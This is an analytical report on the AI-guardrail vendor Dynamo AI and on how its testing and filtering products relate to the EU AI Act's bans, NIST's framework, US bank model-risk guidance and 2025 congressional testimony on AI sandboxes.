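# Dynamo AI and AI regulation: the EU AI Act, NIST and bank model-risk rules

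## What Dynamo AI sells and why it talks about regulation

Dynamo AI is a San Francisco company that sells software for testing, filtering and logging the behaviour of generative AI (systems that produce text and other content) and of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Its customers are mainly banks, other regulated firms and government bodies. The company emphasises regulation when describing itself. *Dynamo AI*, its profile at Y Combinator, the startup accelerator that backed it in 2022, advertises products "to prepare your organization for emerging AI regulations".

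### The company and its products

Vaikkunth Mugunthan and Christian Lau, who both took doctorates at MIT, founded the company in 2021 as DynamoFL. "FL" stands for federated learning, which trains one model across several organisations by moving the model between them instead of the data. MIT CSAIL's *Dynamo AI* (2024), a friendly profile by Mugunthan's former laboratory, traces his interest in the method to an internship at JPMorgan. Banks and healthcare firms wanted it for its privacy guarantees. By late 2023 customers had other worries too, including new AI laws and the misuse of chatbots, and the company widened its range. Mugunthan's *DynamoFL Evolves to Dynamo AI* (April 2024) announced the new name and explained that privacy-preserving training no longer covered what customers needed to put generative AI into use. The legal name remained DynamoFL, Inc., which owns the "Dynamo AI" trademark,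 according to Gleanmark's *DYNAMO AI Trademark*.

The renamed company had three products. DynamoEval tests an AI system for leaks of private data, security holes and hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), and produces reports on the results. Its tests include automated red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the system fail. DynamoEnhance offered ways to fix faults found in testing, including federated learning and the removal of personal data. DynamoGuard runs guardrails, which are filters, often small language models, that check what goes into or comes out of an AI system and can block or flag it. It also logs what they catch. By June 2026 the company's home page, *Manage AI Risk. Productionize Use Cases at Scale*, presented DynamoEval for use before launch and DynamoGuard for use after it, and no longer showed DynamoEnhance.

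MIT CSAIL reported that in July 2024 the company had 45 employees, $19.4 million in funding and customers that included Lenovo, Qualcomm and Aisin. Dynamo AI (2024) announced that the credit-data company Experian had adopted all three products. The company is closely tied to banking through one investor, Canapi Ventures, which Dynamo AI describes as a consortium of 40 of the 100 largest US financial institutions. Customers and partners quoted on the home page praise the products in general terms but give no measurements.

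### One rule, from policy to log

The Playbook, Dynamo AI's 2025 guide to creating, evaluating and monitoring guardrails, uses the running example of a bank that does not want its customer chatbot to give financial advice.

Before using the software, bank staff list the chatbot's risks, asking who will use it, in which countries and with what data, and decide which of those risks a filter could catch. They then write the rule in plain language. Dynamo AI's *How to Create Policy Guardrails*, the Playbook's chapter on this stage, recommends a description of what the rule forbids, a note on where the chatbot will work, and five to ten behaviours each under "allowed" and "disallowed". The model needs the allowed list to learn where the rule stops applying. Under a similar rule against tax advice, a chatbot might state the date on which taxes are due but not advise a customer to file by a certain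 date. Customers' questions and the chatbot's answers need separately worded rules, because a request for advice is rarely phrased like the advice itself.

DynamoGuard next generates a small batch of borderline examples, and whoever wrote the rule labels each one compliant or noncompliant. A listed behaviour should justify each label, and if none does, the rule needs rewriting. The software then produces about 1,000 training examples, some modelled on jailbreaks (prompts that try to trick a model into breaking its rules), and staff can correct the labels before training begins. *DynamoGuard* (Lin, 2024), a product post by the company's head of applied AI, calls the result a "lightweight guard model", a small language model that only classifies text against the rule.

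Before launch, staff test the guardrail on a benchmark, a set of examples whose correct labels they know. Recall is the share of rule-breaking texts that the guardrail catches. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable texts that it wrongly flags. Staff also choose a threshold, the score above which the guardrail treats a text as a violation. Lowering it catches more violations but causes more false alarms, so a team guarding against data theft would set it lower than a team running customer service. Dynamo AI's *How to Evaluate Guardrails* warns against maximizing recall alone, since a guardrail that flags everything has perfect recall but is useless.

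The same chapter recommends a benchmark of at least 100 examples, which is small for a control that a bank may have to defend to a supervisor. If 50 of the 100 break the rule and the guardrail catches 45, its measured recall is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%. False alarms also accumulate as a bank adds rules. Five guardrails that each wrongly flag 2% of acceptable messages, independently of one another, will together flag 1 − 0.98⁵, or nearly 10%, of them. If staff add synthetic examples to the benchmark, generated by software from the same policy wording, those examples may miss the same cases as the training data. Dynamo AI tells customers to audit such examples and to test the guardrail by hand.

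Most of the figures on how well the finished guardrails perform come from the company itself. Lin reported that DynamoGuard detected violations two to three times as well as leading language models. He also reported that LlamaGuard, a filter from Meta, missed 86% of the attacks in two collections of prompt injections, which are texts that hide instructions in a model's input. The comparison favours DynamoGuard, because Dynamo AI tuned it for such attacks, while Meta trained LlamaGuard mainly to recognise harmful content.

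Once the guardrail is live, the bank passes the chatbot's traffic through DynamoGuard, which can run on the bank's own servers and records every check. Dynamo AI's *How to Monitor Guardrails* lists the outcome, the score behind it, the time, the user and the AI system among the data worth keeping. An auditor can then see the guardrail's decisions on a given day and its confidence in each decision. The flags don't show violations the guardrail missed, so reviewers also have to sample ordinary traffic at least daily and label it by hand. If they find that the guardrail keeps missing advice about insurance, they add insurance to the disallowed behaviours, generate new data and retrain the guardrail.

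By Dynamo AI's estimates, creating five guardrails takes about 60 hours of staff time over four weeks, evaluating them takes 15 to 40 hours, and monitoring them takes five to nine hours a week.

### What "compliance" means

The record that process produces is evidence that a bank enforced its own rule. How much that evidence matters depends on the kind of outside rule the bank is subject to, and the rules mentioned in Dynamo AI's publications vary widely in how binding they are.

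The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is a binding law that sets different duties for different types of AI system. It applies in stages, the first of which began on 2 February 2025. Its duties can apply to firms outside Europe, and firms that breach them can be fined. In a Dynamo AI press release, Daniel Ross, the company's head of AI compliance strategy, argued that firms doing business in the EU therefore need "effective and demonstrable controls".

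Supervisory guidance describes what bank examiners regard as sound practice. From 2011, the main US guidance on model risk management, a bank's process for testing, approving and monitoring the models it relies on, was the Federal Reserve letter SR 11-7. The law firm Davis Polk notes that examiners long treated the letter as if it had the force of law, so in practice compliance meant satisfying the examiner. In April 2026, three federal agencies replaced it with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", although the agencies can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, the systems Dynamo AI's products are for. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks must still manage those systems under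 the general expectations for risk management.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework (NIST AI RMF) organises the work of handling AI risk under the headings govern, map, measure and manage. It is voluntary, so a firm can't violate it, and "compliance" loosely means that the firm has chosen to organise its work this way.

### The Playbook's argument

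Dynamo AI makes its general case in the Playbook. In the opening chapter, *Overview*, the company argues that although governments and trade bodies have already published plenty of principles, most firms lack a method for turning them into controls that work on a real system.

The strongest version of the argument is that a written policy can't control a chatbot the way it can bind employees, who read it and can lose their jobs for ignoring it. A chatbot composes a new answer to every question, and customers can phrase their questions in a practically unlimited number of ways, so something has to check the answers as they appear. A regulated firm must also be able to show a supervisor or an auditor that the check works, which requires test results, error rates and logs. In *The AI Playbook You've Been Waiting For*, the post that launched the guide, Ross (2025) wrote that customers kept asking,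 among other things, which metrics they should give to management, audit and regulators. In remarks from April 2026 that Dynamo AI (2026) published, Lau drew the political conclusion that "the path forward is not to slow innovation" but to invest in security, governance and operational controls alongside it.

Dynamo AI sells the controls it recommends, and the Playbook lists building guardrails in-house among the pitfalls, which is a reason to check its argument. Much of the argument is still sound. A bank that cannot show how its chatbot behaves is in a weak position under any of the rules above.

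The argument is narrower than the company's advertising, however. Dynamo AI concedes in the Playbook that guardrails can control only the risks tied to what users type and what models answer. A filter on a lending chatbot does not affect whether the bank was entitled to collect the data behind its credit decisions. The Playbook's stated scope also excludes validation against, or mapping to, the regulations of a particular market. A customer who follows it exactly will have good evidence that the chatbot obeys the bank's policy, but will still need a lawyer to establish that the policy reflects the law. Dynamo AI's product page, *Catch AI Misuse and Failures in Real Time*, makes a broader claim, telling customers to "stay confident that you're secure against emerging regulations", with the EU AI Act as its example. The company has also released ready-made guardrails for the practices that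 Article 5 of the Act bans.

The claim that industry practice shapes later rules belongs to what the Playbook calls the regulatory compliance journey. Dynamo AI's *The AI Risk Management Imperative* divides this journey into three phases:

- In the Regulatory Operating Model phase, regulators' expectations and firms' tolerance for risk take shape. The company placed global enterprises here in 2025, after a year in which US state politicians had introduced close to 700 AI bills.
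- In Standards Development, industry helps to form best-practice standards, which then influence policy.
- In Best Practice Evolution, firms refine their controls through use until they satisfy the standards.

This is an argument for banks to act early, since firms with working controls will have something to show when the standards are written. The chapter gives no example of a control that became a standard, though the history of SR 26-2 partly supports the idea. The agencies attribute the revision to supervisory experience and industry feedback over fifteen years, so practice did influence the rules. But a firm that had bought guardrails to get ahead of the next standard would hardly have expected the result, a looser text that set generative AI aside.

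The Playbook leaves open who in a company should run the guardrails. Under a centralised arrangement, a cross-functional group writes them for every AI system in the firm, which keeps them consistent but can be slow and can miss the needs of particular teams. Under a decentralised one, each product team writes its own, so the rules fit better but are harder to audit across the firm. A hybrid sets common guardrails centrally and lets teams add to them, but requires more coordination. Even for decentralised firms, Dynamo AI recommends that risk, security and legal staff review the teams' work, which is sensible because product teams have launch dates to meet.

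Dynamo AI's *Playbook Management* describes the company's programme for keeping the guide current. Twice a year, the head of AI compliance strategy reviews the text with research and product leaders, and the company sends it to an AI Council of technology and executive leaders at US financial institutions. The company is also to send it to trade associations and policymakers, including members of Congress, for comment at least once a year. The chapter names no council members and does not explain how their comments change the text. As described, this is a vendor consulting its market, and the process is less open than that of a standards body.

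### The Regulatory Roundup

Ross also commented publicly on regulation in his *Regulatory Roundup*, a series of short posts on the company's blog covering February, March and April 2025. The first post appeared five days after the end of the month it covered, and the last appeared four weeks after.

The posts are brief but wide-ranging. Ross (2025) began *Regulatory Roundup* with the first provisions of the EU AI Act and observed that no authority yet existed to enforce them. He planned to watch for signs of what regulators would expect on controls, testing, monitoring and record-keeping. The same post covered US state bills, a report by the brokerage regulator FINRA, a British parliamentary inquiry and a paper on AI model risk from Singapore's central bank. The next instalment covered a roundtable at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the Philippine central bank's plans for AI in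 banking, and Spain's new AI supervisory agency. The April post discussed White House memoranda on federal use of AI, a draft privacy framework from NIST and guidance from Hong Kong.

The posts are mostly description, with pointers to what a compliance officer should read. Ross reported the Virginia governor's veto of a broad AI bill, and the governor's fear that it would drive innovators away, without approving or objecting. He didn't ask a legislature or regulator to adopt a particular rule in any of the posts, but small remarks show his sympathies. He thought the EU's requirement of AI literacy might help companies spread AI across their departments, and he praised a Japanese regulator's concern with the "risk of not taking action" on AI. He also suggested that Singapore's paper might indicate how SR 11-7 would develop, though a year later the US agencies took a different approach to generative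 AI.

The series seems to have ended with the post on April, published on 28 May 2025. In July 2026, the company's list of recent posts showed no later instalment, but the list is incomplete, as it also omits the post on March. Ross remained active in the field, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists him as a representative of Dynamo AI, alongside researchers from universities, AI companies and government bodies.

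## Whether text filters meet the EU AI Act's bans

Dynamo AI launched its ready-made guardrails for Article 5 on 28 January 2025, five days before the bans began to apply. The launch post, *Foundation Guardrails for the EU AI Act* (Ahlawat, 2025), lists five areas: manipulation or deceptive language, social scoring, assessing the risk that someone will commit a crime, biometric categorisation (sorting people by bodily or behavioural traits such as face or voice) and emotion recognition. The guardrails for social scoring, criminal risk and biometric categorisation check both users' inputs and the model's answers. Those for manipulation and emotion recognition check only the answers.

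Ahlawat says staff first studied the law and customers' needs, then trained the guardrails on synthetic data. They tested each guardrail with DynamoEval and manual red-teaming, and benchmarked it against human-labelled examples. Customers can use the guardrails as supplied or adapt them to their own rules.

Ahlawat and the accompanying press release both cite the Act's highest fines, which are up to €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever is higher. For any company with turnover above €500 million, the maximum is the 7% figure.

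The company's claims for the product vary in strength, sometimes on the same page. Ahlawat wrote that the guardrails "facilitate compliance", but also that they were meant to deliver "robust, practical EU AI Act compliance". In the press release, Dynamo AI limited the offer to "text-based AI systems" and said it would help firms avoid the fines. The product page goes furthest, promising that customers are "secure against emerging regulations". A filter that stops some banned uses facilitates compliance, but it would make a firm secure only if it covered every ban and applied the same test as the law.

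### The guardrails beside the legal text

Article 5 originally contained eight bans. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), published two days after the bans took effect, is the fullest official interpretation of them. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added two more bans, which have applied since 2 December 2026.

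| Article 5 ban | January 2025 guardrail | What the text may not show |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Manipulation or deception that distorts behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm | Manipulation or deceptive language (output) | The effect on the person's decision; the harm |
| (b) Exploiting age, disability or a social or economic situation, with the same result | None | The person's situation; the harm |
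| (c) Social scoring that leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to unjustified or disproportionate treatment | Social scoring (input and output) | Where the data came from; what happens to the person |
| (d) Predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality | Criminal offence risk (input and output) | Whether a human assessment rests on other facts |
| (e) Untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases | None | The scraping |
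| (f) Inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Emotion recognition (output) | Use of biometric data; setting; purpose |
| (g) Using biometric data to infer an individual's race, politics, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | Biometric inference or categorisation (input and output) | Whether biometric data was the source |
| (h) Live remote biometric identification in public places for law enforcement, with exceptions | None | The identification; its purpose |
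| (ba) Realistic intimate material of an identifiable person without consent | None | The image or sound; consent |
| (bb) Child sexual abuse material | None | The image or sound |

Three of the original bans therefore have no guardrail of their own. Two of them, on face scraping and live identification, cover acts that don't happen in a conversation, so a text filter could hardly catch them. The lack of a guardrail against exploiting vulnerabilities is more serious, because a chatbot can do that with words alone. In its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), which reviewed whether the bans needed changing, the European Commission judged that the most harmful self-help chatbots might already break bans (a) and (b). The manipulation guardrail may catch some of these chatbots' answers. But a sales message that is fair to most customers could exploit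 one who is deep in debt, and the filter checks only the message.

When a guardrail does match a ban, it usually detects the subject of the ban rather than a breach of it. For example, a bank employee might ask a chatbot to rate a customer's trustworthiness from social media posts, and a filter could reasonably flag the request. But the ban on social scoring depends on what follows, such as the bank refusing a loan because of behaviour unrelated to credit. The European Commission places ordinary credit scoring in the Act's high-risk category, which is lawful under conditions, unless it meets the definition of the ban. A filter that blocked all discussion of scoring customers would therefore obstruct lawful work. It would also miss a scoring model that takes in figures and returns a number, because there would be no text to check.

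The criminal-risk guardrail has a similar difficulty with fraud checks. The Act forbids predicting a crime solely from someone's profile or personality, but it allows AI to support a human assessment based on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. A chatbot could give the same sentence, "this person may commit fraud", to an investigator with a file of evidence and to one with a personality profile. Whether the ban on biometric categorisation applies also depends on the source of the inference. The Commission's examples of banned systems include one that claims to deduce race from a voice. The ban doesn't cover categorisation by clothing or social media activity, so a chatbot that guesses someone's religion from their posts falls outside it, although data protection law may still forbid this.

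A filter is also likely to cover more than the bans do. Because the bans carry the highest fines, the Commission wants authorities to interpret them narrowly. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, likewise calls for case-by-case assessment in *Prohibited practices*. A guardrail applies one general rule to every message, and a cautious customer will want that rule to be broad, so many of the messages it flags will be lawful.

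### An employee's mood, by email and by video

The ban on emotion recognition shows the mismatch most clearly. Article 5(1)(f) refers to AI systems that "infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and education institutions, without mentioning biometric data. The European Commission nevertheless reads the ban as covering only systems that use biometric data, for consistency with the Act's definition of emotion recognition systems. On that reading, the ban covers inferring emotion from facial expressions, posture, voice or the way someone types, but not analysing the sentiment of written text. The law firm CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* reports the same distinction.

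Suppose a manager at a bank pastes an employee's email into a staff chatbot and asks what mood the employee is in, and the chatbot answers that she sounds angry. Dynamo AI's guardrail checks only output, so it doesn't check the request, but it should flag the answer if it works as described. On the Commission's reading, the manager has not broken the emotion ban. Data protection and employment law still apply, and the bank may have good reasons to forbid the practice, but the guardrail would then be enforcing the bank's own policy rather than the ban.

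Now suppose the manager gives an AI system a recording of a video call, and it judges the employee's mood from her face and voice and again answers that she sounds angry. This use is unlawful unless it has a medical or safety purpose, and general stress monitoring doesn't qualify for the medical exception. The Commission counts virtual spaces as workplaces, and its examples of forbidden systems include one that monitors a team's emotional tone through the voices and images in its video calls.

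The guardrail could also flag the second answer if the system produced it as text and sent it through DynamoGuard. But by then the system would have inferred the emotion, which is the act the ban describes. Hiding the result might limit the damage, but it wouldn't clearly make the use lawful. If the system showed a coloured mood score on a dashboard instead, a text filter would have no text to block. Dynamo AI describes the product as being for text-based systems, which seems to exclude this case.

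Whether the emotion ban applies can also depend on the setting. A call centre may not use voice recognition to track its employees' anger, but the ban does not stop it from tracking its customers' anger, though that system would still fall under the high-risk rules. The words "the caller is angry" could describe an employee or a customer, so a filter cannot tell from those words alone whether the ban applies.

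The one sound legal reason for filtering emotional judgements about text is that a court could read Article 5(1)(f) literally and apply it to emails. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. A firm that blocks such answers now protects itself against that possibility but gives up a use that the Commission considers outside the ban. In its 2026 review, the Commission considered requests to extend the ban on emotion recognition to other sensitive settings, such as migration, and saw no immediate need to act.

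### What a filter can contribute

Dynamo AI can answer much of this criticism by pointing to its press release, where Ross made the more modest claim that the guardrails are controls "to support compliance with the law". Such controls can be useful without settling every legal question. The case for them is stronger with general-purpose chatbots, where a filter can stop some of the misuse.

The European Commission expects something close to this from providers, the firms that develop an AI system, or have it developed, and put it on the market or into service. They should take "effective and verifiable measures" against forbidden behaviour that they can reasonably foresee, as far as these measures are feasible and proportionate. The Commission's example is a general-purpose chatbot that might manipulate people into significant harm. The measures it considers suitable include technical safeguards,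 safe design, restrictions on use and information for users. It also expects deployers, the organisations that use the system, not to bypass the provider's guardrails. A bank that commissions its own chatbot may be both provider and deployer, and a tested filter with a log would help it show what measures it had taken.

The support is weaker for bans tied to a very specific purpose, which the Commission says include those on criminal prediction, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. Providers may be able to do little to prevent these uses by technical means, because they often can't know where a customer will use the system or whether an exception applies. The Commission expects them to rely mainly on instructions, human oversight and terms that exclude forbidden uses, and to act when they learn of misuse. Three of Dynamo AI's five guardrails address bans in this group.

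The new bans on sexual material support filters more directly. In a recital, which explains the law's purpose, the European Parliament and Council list "runtime prompt guardrails" and content filtering among the measures a provider could use. If a system could foreseeably produce such material without major technical changes, its provider needs reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent it. Simply installing a filter would not be enough, because the safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

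These bans mainly concern images, video and audio, so a text filter can catch a request but cannot inspect the resulting media. The five launch guardrails don't address the bans, although Dynamo AI separately offers a filter for sexual content in inputs and responses. Most banks will have little need for the guardrails or the filter to comply with these bans. A deployer breaks the new bans only if it intentionally uses a system to make the forbidden material.

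A bank is more likely to breach Article 5 through a tool unconnected to its chatbot than through the chatbot itself. The human resources department might buy software that reads candidates' emotions in video interviews, which the Commission regards as forbidden, or a call-centre manager might switch on a voice-analysis feature for staff. A clean DynamoGuard log covers only the traffic that passed through DynamoGuard, so to find such systems the bank needs an inventory of the AI it uses and someone to ask what each system does.

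### Error rates

Ahlawat wrote that the company had done its own benchmarking of each of the five guardrails, but neither her post nor the press release gives a detection rate or false-alarm rate for any of them. The performance figures Lin published in 2024 predate these guardrails and so don't measure them.

The software company Red Hat makes similar claims for a competing product, the security firm F5's filter package for the EU AI Act. Red Hat says the package can block or flag interactions that violate the Act's prohibitions, but it doesn't report error rates either. The filters can block a message, let it through but flag it for review, or mask sensitive data in it. Flagging for review suits Article 5 better than automatic blocking because a person can look up the facts that the text leaves out.

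Even good error rates on a text benchmark wouldn't show how well a guardrail detects breaches of the Act. People who label a benchmark from text alone can agree on whether an answer describes someone's mood, but they can't tell whether the system analysed the person's face. If a guardrail caught 95% of such answers, its recall would be 95% for talk about emotions but unknown for breaches of Article 5(1)(f). A test of legal accuracy would have to give lawyers the whole case, including the data, the setting and the purpose, and compare their judgements with the filter's results. It would also have to report results for each ban separately, because a good average could hide a guardrail that rarely works.

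### Enforcement and the new dates

Ahlawat told customers that enforcement would begin in February 2025. Ross was more accurate that March in saying that no authority yet existed to enforce the bans. The bans applied to companies from 2 February, but companies could not be fined until 2 August 2025, as the law firm Matheson's *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act* had explained the previous year. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* dates the start of enforcement to that August, while the European Commission dates it to 2 August 2026. The dates differ because the Act's provisions on fines took effect a year before those on market surveillance, under which authorities investigate AI systems.

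Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their national authorities. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had notified the Commission of their single point of contact, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. In May 2026, the Commission said member states had still not finished naming authorities.

Since August 2026, responsibility for enforcing Article 5 has been split between national market surveillance authorities and the Commission's AI Office. National authorities handle most cases, acting on their own initiative or after a complaint. Under the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office alone supervises AI systems whose provider, or another firm in the same group, also made the underlying general-purpose model, with some exceptions. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search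 engines. A bank that builds a chatbot on another company's model will therefore normally answer to a national authority.

The AI Office can inspect premises, demand access to AI systems and order operators to keep data and documents. That partly answers Ross's question about what record-keeping regulators would expect, but only for the systems the Office supervises. The Office's separate powers over general-purpose models also took effect on 2 August, with fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) described criticism in October of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

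Negotiators agreed on the Omnibus in May 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July. Besides adding the two bans, it postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules for uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also softened the AI literacy duty that Ross had welcomed. Firms must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but do not have to guarantee any particular level.

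Dynamo AI's launch material deals only with Article 5, and Ross's first post on the Act adds only AI literacy. Other parts of the law may matter more to a bank. Since August 2026, providers have had to design chatbots so that users know they are talking to a machine, and a filter for forbidden practices doesn't tell them that. The duties for general-purpose models fall mainly on the companies that develop them. The high-risk rules will require risk management, data governance, technical documentation and human oversight for credit scoring. DynamoEval's reports could supply part of that documentation for a text-based system, but the bank would still need separate evidence about its scoring model's data and decisions.

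## Bank model-risk guidance and the 2025 testimony to Congress

US banks have long had to keep evidence about their scoring models, and for 15 years the guidance SR 11-7 set out what that evidence should look like. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it jointly in April 2011, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. Dynamo AI quotes it in the Playbook. In September 2025, Christian Lau told Congress that guidance of this kind might need revising for generative AI. The agencies revised it seven months later but left generative AI out.

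### What SR 11-7 asked of banks

The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the letter that introduced SR 11-7, defines a model as a quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. A credit score is one example. The letter also lists measuring compliance with internal limits and "maintaining the formal control apparatus of the bank" among the uses of models. It warns that a model can cause harm if it is wrong, or if it is sound but a bank uses it for an unsuitable purpose.

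The first part of the guidance covered development and use. Developers had to state the model's purpose, justify its design, check that the data suited the bank's business, and test the model with extreme inputs to find where it stopped working. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), attached in full to the letter, warned against relying on a model's users to find its faults, since people rarely challenge a result that favours them.

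Validation was therefore a separate task, generally for staff who had not built the model, did not use it and had no stake in its approval. They checked whether the design made sense, monitored the model in use and compared its outputs with actual outcomes. The agencies called the underlying principle "effective challenge", meaning that reviewers needed the incentive to criticise the model, the skill to do it well and enough influence to get the model changed. Banks had to review each model at least once a year, and the same expectations applied to models they bought from vendors.

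The third part, on governance, made the board and senior management responsible for model risk management as a whole. Banks were expected to keep an inventory of their models and to document each one in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it worked. Internal audit was to check that the process was effective.

Much of this suits a model that predicts loan defaults, because the bank eventually learns which borrowers defaulted. A chatbot's answer has no comparable outcome, so someone has to read it and decide whether it was right, and two readers may disagree.

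### The Playbook's table

Dynamo AI says the Playbook incorporates the main principles of model-risk guidance, and supports this with a table of extracts from three documents. The extracts come from SR 11-7, the supervisory statement SS1/23 from the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, and the paper on AI model risk from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS).

The SR 11-7 extract has five points, all on testing and uncertainty. The British extracts cover biased data, comparison with alternative "challenger" models, the handling of model limitations, and documentation. The Singaporean extracts cover representative test data, the choice of model, and methods for explaining which inputs drive a model's output. The table doesn't match any extract to a step in the Playbook, though some matches are easy to see. For instance, testing a guardrail with jailbreaks is a reasonable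 equivalent of testing a credit model with extreme values.

The SR 11-7 extract is accurate, but it comes entirely from Section IV, on development and use. That section ends with the warning that it is "not enough" for developers and users to understand and accept a model, because the bank as a whole bears the risk. The table contains nothing from the sections on validation and governance that follow, which take up about 12 of the document's 21 pages. The other two sets of extracts also come from passages on model development.

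Other Playbook chapters fill part of the gap. The daily labelling of ordinary traffic serves as ongoing monitoring. It is also a form of outcomes analysis, because a person judges whether the guardrail was right. The Playbook also advises that risk, security and legal staff review product teams' guardrails, which is a step towards independent challenge. But the person who writes a rule also labels its borderline examples, so a bank following SR 11-7 would have needed someone else with the authority to delay the launch to check those labels.

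Dynamo AI could have drawn a better argument from SR 11-7 than the one in its table. Where a bank could not fully validate a model before using it, the agencies expected "other compensating controls" to reduce the uncertainty. A bank that can't explain why a language model gave a particular answer could limit what the model can say, for example with a guardrail. This would have been a reason to add a guardrail, though the bank would still have had to validate what it could.

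### Lau's testimony

Lau testified on 18 September 2025 before the U.S. House Financial Services Committee's subcommittee on digital assets, financial technology and AI. On the House's *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form*, he stated that he represented DynamoFL Inc. and named it as an organisation with an interest in the hearing's subject.

His main claim was that risk management holds back AI in finance more than technology does. For nearly every AI project that succeeds, another never reaches production because the institution struggles to manage the risk, according to the company's summary (Dynamo AI, 2025). That ratio comes from the company's experience with its customers. It may not hold for banks in general, because firms that approach a vendor of risk controls are likely to have trouble with risk.

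*How Actionability Can Build Trust in Generative AI*, by Hsu, the former acting head of the OCC, similarly describes regulatory uncertainty as a barrier to generative AI in banking and singles out SR 11-7. FinRegLab (2026) also found that people and processes in finance were still catching up with the technology, and that generative AI needed new tools and guardrails. But it added that established firms also had to rethink their data, infrastructure and staffing, which guardrails do not address.

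PYMNTS's *House Hearing Spotlights Banking’s AI Promise and Pitfalls* quotes Lau as saying that "it is impossible to determine exactly how or why" a generative model gave its response. He concluded from this that existing guidance, evaluation methods and controls might need to change. SR 11-7 asked validators to examine a model's theory, assumptions and choice of variables, but a bank that rents a large language model can do little of that.

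Lau also named less often discussed risks, including that a bank may depend on a model developed in a hostile country or on a single AI provider. A bank also needs to keep control of its own "ground truth", meaning its definitions, policies and tolerance for risk. He thought AI agents carried the most risk, because firms hand them decisions that people used to make. The company proposed using AI to address most of these problems, through automated red-teaming, guardrails and monitoring.

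Lau asked Congress to act on four recommendations:

- Create regulatory sandboxes, supervised arrangements in which firms try out a technology under adjusted rules.
- Support a growing market of independent AI evaluators and guardrail providers.
- Support discussion among regulators, standard-setters and industry about the future of model risk management.
- Call on financial and national security agencies to plan for attacks that use AI, especially AI agents.

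The second would directly help Dynamo AI, which sells both evaluation and guardrails. It may still be worthwhile, because a bank benefits when someone other than the model's developer tests the model. But a company is not an independent evaluator of its own guardrails. If Congress wanted independent evaluation, it would have to decide whether one vendor could supply both the guardrails and the evidence that they work.

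### The dispute over sandboxes

Lau praised H.R. 4801, the Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act. He thought it balanced innovation and governance while educating regulators, and he cited Dynamo AI's part in sandbox programmes in Singapore. The American Fintech Council (2025), an industry association, reaffirmed its support for the bill that December.

The advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform opposes the House bill. Its policy brief, *Sandbox or Quicksand* (Woodall, 2026), addresses the version that the House Financial Services Committee passed on 24 June 2026 and a companion provision in the Senate's digital-asset bill. Lau had endorsed the House bill nine months before the committee passed this amended version. Woodall describes the House's differences from the Senate text as few and very modest, so Woodall and Lau disagree about much the same proposal.

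Under the bill, a financial firm would name the rules it wanted an agency to waive or modify for an AI project and propose an "alternative compliance strategy". The agency would have to approve the application if it was "more likely than not" to meet the bill's conditions. The agency could then enforce the affected rules only through the approved strategy.

Suppose a bank wants to use a chatbot to explain loan refusals. It asks for relief from the rule that customers must receive accurate and specific reasons, and instead offers a guardrail, a log and a weekly review of sampled answers. If the agency agrees and the chatbot starts giving vague reasons, the agency can check whether the weekly reviews took place, but it may be unable to enforce the original rule. A sandbox that allows such substitutions could increase demand for products like DynamoGuard, because firms would need safeguards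 to offer in place of the rules.

Woodall objects that the bill doesn't require projects to comply with fair-lending law, tell customers they are part of a test or let them opt out. Projects must last at least a year, but the bill sets no maximum. An agency would have to go to court to stop a project that put consumers in "immediate danger". The House version also allows cease-and-desist orders, but only against harm that is "unmitigable or irreparable". Woodall argues that an order would then come too late.

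Woodall predicts that firms will propose strategies that exclude supervision and that the current regulators will accept them. But the bill lets agencies attach further conditions and preserves their power to act against fraud, market manipulation and unsafe banking. The objection to the approval standard is stronger because it rests on the bill's wording, under which an agency with serious doubts about a project might still have to approve it. Lau's argument that regulators learn about AI from sandboxes doesn't answer this objection, since they could learn just as much from a sandbox they were free to refuse.

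Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation, testified at the same hearing and took a position between the two. She told the subcommittee "I am a fan of sandboxes", as PYMNTS reported, but wanted them to include accountability and continuous monitoring. In *Written Testimony of Nicol Turner Lee* (2025), she criticised waivers that let companies avoid the consequences of breaking rules, using a framework from Senator Ted Cruz, not H.R. 4801, as her example. She also pointed out that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had found that its own experiments entrenched a single firm's advantages.

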